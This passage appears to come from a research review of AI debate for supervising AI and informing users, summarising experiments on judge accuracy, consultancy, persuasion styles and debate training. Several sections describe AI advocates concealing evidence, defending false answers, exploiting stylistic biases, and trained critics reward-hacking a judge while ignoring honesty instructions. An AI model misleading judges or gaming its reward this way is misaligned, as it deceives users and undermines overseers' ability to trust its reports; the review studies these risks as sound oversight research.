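Seeing the arguments made no statistically significant difference in any comparison. Two reviewers gave the arguments an average score of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing doesn't explain the result.

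One question asked judges for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This fully refutes the argument, but a judge can't confirm it without reading the whole story.

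### Human debaters against a single consultant

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The judge could comment and ask questions after every round and decided when to end the debate. Each debater could reveal up to 250 characters of verified quotation per round. For comparison, other judges questioned a single human consultant, who was allowed twice as much text.

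Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team introduced consultancy partway through data collection, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched. Still, 84 per cent is high given how little information the judges had. In 91 per cent of debates they began within five points of 50–50, and on average the debaters showed them only 3.5 per cent of the story.

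The opponent was useful mainly for exposing evidence that the other side concealed. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant had held back the key evidence and the judge's questions failed to bring it out. Under the economists' models, a rival should expose this kind of omission. The most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates was that the honest debater had missed important evidence (46 per cent). In 25 per cent of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply.

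The judges' scores were less encouraging than their accuracy. They stated a probability for each answer and scored

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they continued the debate).

A judge who says 50–50 at the outset and stops scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer only a 5 per cent chance scores about −4.3, so confident mistakes are heavily penalised. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so those who questioned a consultant would have scored better on average by saying 50–50 immediately. The deduction for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. Even in debates, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90 per cent sure.

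Debates between two copies of GPT-4 showed no benefit over a GPT-4 consultant. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with the debates and 80 per cent with the consultant. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one, so they could already catch most of its false arguments and an opponent had little to add.

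### AI debaters and persuasiveness

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters. The study used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, to write 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and two debaters together had the same word limit as one consultant. The 21 human judges were selected from 30 people for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

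| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements on the same 47 questions. The 60 per cent figure comes from a different set of questions and the 89 per cent figure from an earlier group of readers, so comparisons with those rows are rougher. Even so, people who read a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story. They were also good at knowing when to trust their verdicts. In the cases where they were at least 75 per cent confident, about two-thirds of the total, they were right 94 per cent of the time. Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

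Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' skill at winning affects the judge's accuracy. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models, with a model as judge, and rated each version on its wins, much as chess players are rated. Every version won more often when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive versions. When copies of the same debater then faced each other on new questions, the more persuasive debaters produced more accurate verdicts. With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as persuasiveness increased, because the added skill helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones. A smaller test with human judges was consistent with the debate result, as they were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

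This is some of the strongest evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But better debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations. When software checks every quotation, a debater becomes persuasive partly by finding good evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right.

### How much the quotations contribute

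The early failures and later successes conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the relevant extracts. The later studies compared debate with a single advocate who lies half the time and chooses all the extracts. Debate could beat that advocate just by showing the judge the right passages.

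Khan and colleagues gave a model judge arguments alone, quotations alone or both together. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting the debaters explain their quotations made the judge less accurate because explanation gives the dishonest side room to mislead. Human judges also seem to favour quotations, as 81 per cent of the 16 surveyed said they relied mostly on them. Kenton and colleagues consider this reliance on quotations a weakness of the story test, since people overseeing a more capable AI may have no such tool.

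Evidence from human debaters suggests that debate does more than show judges quotations. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, and their sessions ran longer, yet judges did worse with consultants. This is probably because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the same story can't refute it, and a list of quotations doesn't include that test. It is unclear how much the test helps people, because the only people who saw extracts with neither the arguments nor the story were in a pilot that Parrish and colleagues ran to choose judges and time limits.

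For a public tool, I'd give the quotations more weight than the arguments. A system that finds the strongest passages on each side and lets the user open them might provide much of the benefit of debate without any advocate defending a falsehood.

### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on more than stories, using only AI judges. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

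On tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with no help. But every judge did better when it could read the article than when it had a debate.

When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate still usually beat consultancy, but it no longer reliably beat the judge answering alone. On the text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. More persuasive debaters also made less difference than in Khan and colleagues' study.

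Khan and colleagues had found the same limit. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better with GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions. On very hard science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

Part of the explanation is the judge's starting knowledge. Without the debaters, a judge who hasn't seen the story can only guess, so almost any relevant fact helps. A judge who can already answer most of the questions has less to gain, and a good argument for the wrong answer can lead it to abandon a right one. The other part is weak reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and attributed 11 of them to the judge's logical errors. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge didn't take this into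 account. In 6 of 12 failures on a set of questions about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

These disappointing results come from models and may not carry over to people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepared their judges to answer questions directly, not to weigh debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, which had no hidden text, debates about unfamiliar technologies helped people but mostly didn't help weaker model judges. Barnes and colleagues' 2019 physics debates also had no hidden text, yet even motivated people couldn't judge free-form debates reliably.

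### When a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts

When nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps in some cases but not others. Elasky and colleagues' experiments with critics give the most specific explanation so far of what separates these cases. The critic was a copy of the stronger model that had written the solution, and the judge saw the whole problem and solution.

An obvious guess is that a critic helps because checking a solution is easier than finding one. The stronger models were indeed better at checking. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems themselves but scored 76 to 91 per cent when they assessed solutions. But this was true of all five pairs of models, including the two in which the critic didn't help. In the other three, two conditions held:

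- The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the criticism as a claim to check and didn't just take it as testimony.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In the successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, from n points. Each point has a "subtree size", the number of points in the branch that starts there, and these sizes had to add up to a given number s. The program rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n, but it should have rejected any s below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total. With three points, the smallest total comes from one point with two others hanging from it, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

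Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, so the judge only had to confirm the flaw. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected the program.

In the failed case, the critic was just as helpful. It correctly warned that a program would give the wrong output when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, and in the row for n = 0 it mistakenly wrote that the program had a special rule for that case. It then dismissed the criticism with high confidence.

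Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The judge's accuracy was also within about three points of the critic's. This is useful for a weak judge, but it suggests that the critic's accuracy limits the judge's. A user who ends up no more accurate than the critic could have accepted its verdict without reading the reasons, provided they had some other basis for trusting it.

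Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critic helped the more capable pairs, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. One gain shrank from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Checking doesn't always help either, because the judge may not be able to do it well. Kenton and colleagues found that telling judges to reason before deciding tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference, perhaps because weak judges trusted their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

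When a layperson asks about a medicine, the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions is probably easy to meet, since a good model will usually be better than the user at spotting a wrong answer. The second is harder to meet, because the user can confirm a critic's objection such as "the study you cited excluded people over 65" only by opening the study and finding the right line.

### Extra rounds of argument

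Longer debates have not worked better with model judges, though the theory of debate suggests they should because it depends on reply and counter-reply. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and got their best accuracy after one or two, and the weakest judge got markedly worse after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference on their tasks when they cut debates from three rounds to one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one and two turns with models trained to debate. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, removing the later exchanges left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged.

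The story test may be partly responsible. If the first quotations settle the question, a rebuttal can add nothing, which Kenton and colleagues list among the test's drawbacks. Elasky and colleagues say that later rounds might still be valuable in training, but they didn't test this.

Less is known about how the length of a debate affects human judges. A second turn didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' follow-up. But some of Michael and colleagues' judges answered wrongly because they stopped before either side could reply, and none of the judges Khan and colleagues surveyed said they usually decided after the first round. Neither of those later teams compared short debates with long ones for people who couldn't see the story. There is currently a reasonable case for letting each side answer the other once, but little evidence for much longer debates.

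### How far a hidden story resembles a lack of expertise

Like the judge, someone asking about a medicine has too much evidence to read, but the advocates can search it. In the story experiments, two opposed advocates reduced thousands of words to a few sentences, from which a stranger could usually pick the right answer.

But the judges in these experiments lack only the text, and they can understand a line from a science-fiction story once they see it. A patient who reads a sentence from a drug trial report may not know that the trial was too short to detect a rare side effect, and reading more of the report won't necessarily help. The weaker results when nothing was hidden from the judge suggest that debate is less good at closing this gap in skill. Michael and colleagues say they tested only a limited kind of expertise, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* repeats the caution that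 their result covers a single domain.

A story's text also settles what happens in it, whereas medical studies contradict one another, and some are bad. Software that checks quotations would confirm that a sentence appears in a study even if the study is worthless. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to debates that quote published research, where the body of evidence is much larger. They also note that models learn things in training that they can't easily cite.

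Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and one of the two answers was always right. Outside the experiment, users ask vague questions, and sometimes both advocates' answers are wrong. People also often have strong feelings about vaccines or diets, but not about the plot of a forgotten story from the 1950s.

Finally, the judges who did well had practice. Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges, then ran five weeks of preliminary experiments with them. Many of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters, and all the judges learned the right answer after every session. The 194 online workers in the first study were probably closest to the general public, and the arguments didn't help them. However, those workers could also search the story, which left the advocates less to add.

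## Whether debate corrects people who already hold an opinion

The story experiments can't show how debate affects people who already hold an opinion. Two other studies tested people more like real users. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with known views on COVID-19 and had them judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues found out which way people leaned on technologies they knew little about, then asked them questions about those technologies. In both studies, people were right more often after a debate than before it, but did not improve after hearing a single adviser that was wrong about half the time.

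### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 Americans and chose 68. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then heard from one or two GPT-4o advisers and answered again. The advisers could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, which the participants couldn't read for themselves. The single adviser's instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty".

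There were 448 sessions in each format, and people's accuracy changed as follows:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. According to the study's summary, debate helped the mainstream group most, because they were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, against 4.7 points for sceptics. That difference comes from consultancy, which made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. When the single adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream participants kept that answer 39.5 per cent of the time and sceptics 60.9 per cent. The sceptics'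 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups in how much the format mattered.

The groups also started at nearly the same accuracy, so scepticism about vaccines evidently didn't determine people's answers to questions such as whether men develop more antibodies than women. Correcting a sceptic on a claim like that is easier than changing their mind about vaccines, and the study measured only the correction of specific claims.

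A bigger problem is that Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two formats at random. All 68 did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges were more careful and already had practice. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, which suggests they knew little more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments. This casts more doubt on the ten-point gap between the formats than on the seven-point rise during the debates.

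Debate also improved calibration, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is much worse. People were overconfident in both formats, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure.

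In the first version of the study, only AI judges assessed climate claims. Rahman and colleagues added human judges for climate in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, and reported that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The gap on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the gap on climate was presumably nearer 4.

### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided the assignment problem by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard much about, including controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that people have, or have not, built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two narrower statements, read a three-round debate about them between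 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true one says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one says that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable. In the debate, one advocate pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this immediately, but a reader who has never heard of it has to decide which advocate to believe.

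Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 in consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started ten points lower, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and so had more room to improve. With groups this small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for debate is mainly how much accuracy changed within each group.

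Two of the other experiments give a better estimate of that change, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent among 127 people in one, and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent among 105 in the other. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, it rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. That gain of about ten points is too large to be due to chance, but well short of the sixteen points in the study's headline result.

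In the main experiment, 45 people held the wrong general view, and their accuracy on the narrower statements rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent after debate. Accuracy among the 47 people with the right general view rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. The mistaken group improved considerably, but after hearing the truth argued over three rounds, they still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Neither group's change is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

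Carro and colleagues also checked whether people learned anything beyond the statement under debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. For instance, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to accept that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak. The second question may have been easier, and 58.4 per cent is not reliably better than guessing (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67 per cent).

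Confidence-weighted group votes had the highest accuracy in the study, rising from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. After collecting the data, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than an ordinary majority vote, so there is little reason to think the weighting mattered.

People's confidence after a debate was still a useful signal of whether they were right. Those who were at least 75 per cent sure were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. That is well below the 94 per cent that Khan and colleagues found at the same threshold in debates about hidden stories. But rising confidence did not indicate rising accuracy. Consultancy increased average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy slipped. When people discussed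 a debate together afterwards, they became surer of their answers without getting more of them right.

### How debate protects right answers

An average gain can come from correcting people who were wrong or from not misleading people who were right. The published figures from both studies are enough to separate these effects. For the technologies, the debate figures below combine the three groups of readers.

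| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technologies, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more mistaken people than a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Its only advantage was that it led fewer people to abandon right answers.

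The pattern also holds for people who were confident in their answers. In the COVID-19 study, among people who were at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer, a third changed it after a debate and 42 per cent after consultancy, though this difference may be due to chance. Among those equally confident in a right answer, 13 per cent gave it up after a debate and 27 per cent after consultancy.

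An opponent may weaken whatever the other side says, true or false. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser arguing for the right answer to someone who was mistaken succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when a rival argued against it in a debate. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer to someone who had been right succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a debate. Debate therefore reduced successful corrections by 30 percentage points and successful misleading by 36. This makes it useful if the adviser is often wrong, but harmful if the adviser is nearly always right.

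### How accurate a single adviser would have to be

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable baseline for research on training, because developers want to know whether people can supervise an AI they have no grounds to trust. In an online discussion of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues said they scored consultancy by the judge's verdict because they were interested in the feedback a consultant would get in training. They added that the consultant's own accuracy is the more appropriate measure of how well it performs.

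Consultancy is a very weak comparison for debate when the user is a member of the public, who would otherwise ask an ordinary assistant. Neither study tested an ordinary assistant, but Rahman and colleagues report results for each position the adviser took, and these allow a rough estimate of how one would perform. They did not make this estimate themselves.

In 218 sessions the adviser argued for the right answer, and people finished with the right answer in 183 of them, or 84 per cent. In the other 230 it argued for the wrong answer, and people finished right in 86, or 37 per cent. If an adviser is right in a share p of cases, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

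0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

This equals debate's 70.1 per cent when p is about 0.70, so a single adviser that was right about 70 per cent of the time would have matched debate. With an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would have been right in about 79 per cent of cases, nine points more than with debate.

If every session counts as independent, sampling error puts the estimate between roughly 58 and 83 per cent. The true range is wider because the same people judged several claims. The break-even point is about 74 per cent for people with mainstream views and 63 per cent for sceptics. To match the gain from debate rather than the final accuracy, an adviser would have to be right about 66 per cent of the time.

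The assumption that people would respond in the same way is certainly not exactly true. Jones and colleagues found that people became much easier to mislead after seeing an adviser proved right several times. But the result is less sensitive to this than one might expect. If people trusted the adviser so much that they copied its answers, they would be right exactly as often as it was, and the break-even point would still be 70 per cent.

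A more serious worry is that real assistants don't make mistakes at random. They may err mostly on claims that many websites repeat, and users could find those errors especially hard to spot. The adviser in the experiment defended whichever answer it drew, including some that were probably easy to recognize as wrong. If people caught fewer of a real assistant's errors than of the adviser's, the assistant would need to be somewhat more accurate than the formula implies.

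On some questions, people would do far better to copy a current model's answer than to read a debate. When Carro and colleagues put their technology questions to AI models without showing them a debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent. People who had read a debate were right less than 60 per cent of the time. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. A single assistant would do worse on questions where they weren't, but the honest advocate in a debate would lack the same facts.

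### Why AI judges are a poor guide to human ones

Researchers often use AI models as cheap substitutes for human judges. In these two studies, people and models reacted to debates quite differently.

Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on Carro and colleagues' technology questions from 85 to 90 per cent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance, and lowered the small model Gemma 3 4B's from 72 to 48 per cent. The researchers suggest that the larger models had little to gain because they could already answer most of the questions.

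To make the models more like people, the researchers instructed some of them to start from a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13 to 8 per cent after it read the debates, whereas the accuracy of people with the same kind of false belief rose from 20 to 44 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model was instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were good enough, and it may have given more weight to the first instruction.

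Debate appeared to work better when Rahman and colleagues simulated their participants by giving GPT-4o each person's demographic details and COVID-19 opinions. The simulated people were right after 78.5 per cent of debates when the advocates knew their profile, compared with 70.1 per cent for the real ones. But a simulated person gave the same verdict as the real person in only 66 per cent of debates, which was no better than GPT-4o did without any profile. A developer who tested a debate product on simulated users could therefore badly misjudge how much it would help real ones.

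### Lasting effects and more skilful advocates

In both studies, people gave their final answers in the same session, so nobody knows how long the corrections last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that over a third of a single chatbot's effect remained after a month. The effect of debate could last longer or fade faster, since someone who has heard a false claim answered may be better prepared for it next time, or may later remember the claim and forget the answer.

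The participants were also more attentive than most users would be. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded those who finished too quickly or failed a check that they had read the material, and dropped some others to balance the groups. They also told participants not to look anything up. This may have made debate look less useful than it would be at home, where a reader could quickly search for Concorde.

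The advocates had not trained to win debates or practised on human judges. In each study, both sides were copies of the same model, so any mistake they shared went unchallenged. The truthful side may also have had an advantage in the COVID-19 debates, because the researchers found reliable sources easily but often had to search unreliable websites for misleading ones.

Carro and colleagues point out that their results describe debate's average performance when each advocate defends a statement the researchers fixed in advance. People gave up about 15 per cent of the right answers they started with, and would probably give up more if advocates could steer a debate towards the judge's likely mistakes.

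## When style and skill at persuasion outweigh correctness

If skill at persuasion helps the advocate who is right more than the one who is wrong, better advocates make judges more accurate, as Khan and colleagues found in their debates about stories hidden from the judges. But skill might help both advocates equally. A polished false argument can then beat a plain true one, and the user can't tell that this has happened.

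### Detective stories with a known culprit

Liu and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 study using four short mysteries with published solutions. In each debate, one advocate accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had found most suspicious. Both advocates knew the whole story, but the judges read only the debate.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. In an altered debate, one side argued in a style meant to exploit one of four biases: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer arguments, overlooking bad logic, and trusting technical language. Liu and colleagues altered the true accusation as often as the false one and kept the facts of the story the same. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who read too fast or failed a question about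 the story. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

People chose the first speaker 66.9 per cent of the time when that speaker had the altered style, and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the altered side was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 points for bad logic to 11.1 for longer arguments. With only about 75 people for each bias, none of the estimates was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that the four effects differed.

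The styles seem to have helped true and false accusations about equally. By the published figures, people correctly named the culprit in just over 51 per cent of both the plain and the altered debates. If the styles had mainly helped the false side, accuracy would have fallen. But there were only 72 judgements of plain debates, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

The 51 per cent is also a poor result for debate itself, because people did hardly better than chance even with unaltered speeches. The task was hard by design. The evidence allowed two readings, the wrong suspect was tempting, and nobody could look anything up.

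### How far the 8.6 points apply to ordinary debates

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away. Because they selected debates that swayed judges, an advocate that just happened to be wordy or technical would probably have a smaller effect than they found. A company that tested its advocates on users could get a larger effect, since nobody in this study tailored the arguments to the reader.

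The opponents were also at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent's rebuttal answered an argument that the judge never saw. An opponent who could point out a fallacy or restate the jargon in plain words might have reduced the effect. The experiment therefore measures how well a style works when nobody objects to it, which is a weaker test of debate than it first appears.

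In the plain debates, 70.8 per cent of people chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had the altered style. So the styles may have helped only the side that spoke second, though again 72 people are too few to establish this.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true accusation came first and 41 per cent when it came second, a bigger difference than any style produced. But the true accusation had the same position in every version of a story, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy among people who explained their choice ranging from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another.

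Few people noticed that a debate had been altered. After judging an altered debate, 55 per cent reported some biased arguing, but so did 49 per cent of those who had read a plain one. Only 30 per cent picked out the altered side. They were less likely than the others to believe it (48 against 63 per cent), but no better at naming the culprit. The altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting it for its style meant rejecting true conclusions as well as false ones. Experience of judging debates didn't help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

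### What Liu and colleagues suggest for users

Liu and colleagues write that having language models present competing arguments to users "would not necessarily diminish persuasion risk", and they expect arguments tailored to the individual to leave even more room for manipulation.

Their experiment only partly supports the first half of that warning. Style still mattered when two sides argued, but the experiment had no condition with a single persuader, so it can't show whether adding a second advocate reduces the risk. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study did compare one persuader with two opposing ones. Adding an opponent made people much less likely to give up a right answer, so an opponent can be worth having even if some of the risk remains.

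Liu and colleagues propose remedies drawn from courtrooms and debating competitions. Before choosing a winner, the judge would use a checklist or explicit criteria to assess how good each side's evidence is, whether its logic holds, and whether it answered the other side. A product could easily put those questions to a user. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this would work.

They also found that people who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for everyone else who gave reasons, and they suggest directing users towards this kind of evidence. Most of the difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which marks on a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, people who relied on physical evidence were right 85 per cent of the time, and the others 25 per cent. In a story about a missing student, people who relied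 on it did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect people from style, since those who cited it in altered debates sided with the altered advocate 69 per cent of the time. A checklist might help most when it points to the evidence that settles the particular question, but someone would have to know which evidence that is.

### Training advocates to win

Liu and colleagues told their advocates which style to use. If a company instead rewarded its advocates for winning, they would learn whatever works, which might be presenting better evidence or using more effective tricks.

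The first encouraging result came in 2024, in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to win debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The training rewarded the debater only for winning the judge's approval and never used the right answers.

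The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent. Training raised its success rate from 36 to 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant seems to have quoted less and repeated itself more. The consultant's gains carried over much less well to a different judge than the debaters' did. The debaters' gains carried over almost perfectly, which suggests they had learned to argue better in general.

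Arnesen and his co-authors then separated the benefit of hearing two cases from the benefit of having the advocates answer each other:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows came from hearing a case for each answer, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Refutation, which the theory of debate depends on, can account for at most about two points. For stories like these, a product could get most of the benefit by showing two independent cases side by side.

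Two studies from 2026 trained stronger models to solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked their solutions. In the first, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic made the solver cheat less, and the judge remained about as good at telling right from wrong solutions. With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, whereas without one it peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. A solver trained with the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

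In the second study, by Wells and others, solutions also improved, but the judge became less reliable as the critics learned to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the model in that study could already solve most of its problems at the start, and that the researchers had limited how long it could reason. But they also think critics trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

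Their remedy was to limit each criticism to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, so it must have been winning against correct solutions too. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

In a user-facing debate, the judge's reliability matters more than the solver's accuracy. If training the advocates makes the user easier to mislead, the safeguard has failed, no matter how good the first advocate's answer was.

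Instructions to be honest seem to stop working under this kind of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the critic to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic they had told to attack. A company that rewards its advocates for winning over users should expect the reward to outweigh any instructions to be honest.

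The same effect can work in favour of the truth. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver ended up about as accurate as one without it. They think the easiest way to win was to solve the problem. This is good evidence that lies are hard to defend, at least in mathematics, where the judge can check many steps. The researchers warn that on subjective questions, judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

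One of their smaller experiments is less encouraging. They used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. The same model could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, which suggests that an advocate may know the truth and still argue for it poorly.

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same pressures in 2026 without training any model. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and favoured the ones that a weak judge liked best. This raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual logic puzzles, but on programming problems accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic largely reversed the loss of accuracy on the programming problems, and selecting the most effective criticisms made essentially no further difference. An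 ordinary critic may therefore give most of the protection, in which case a developer could avoid the risks of training one to win. However, the method can only select from what a model already produces, so it would miss tactics that emerge during long training.

### Whether confident wrong answers win

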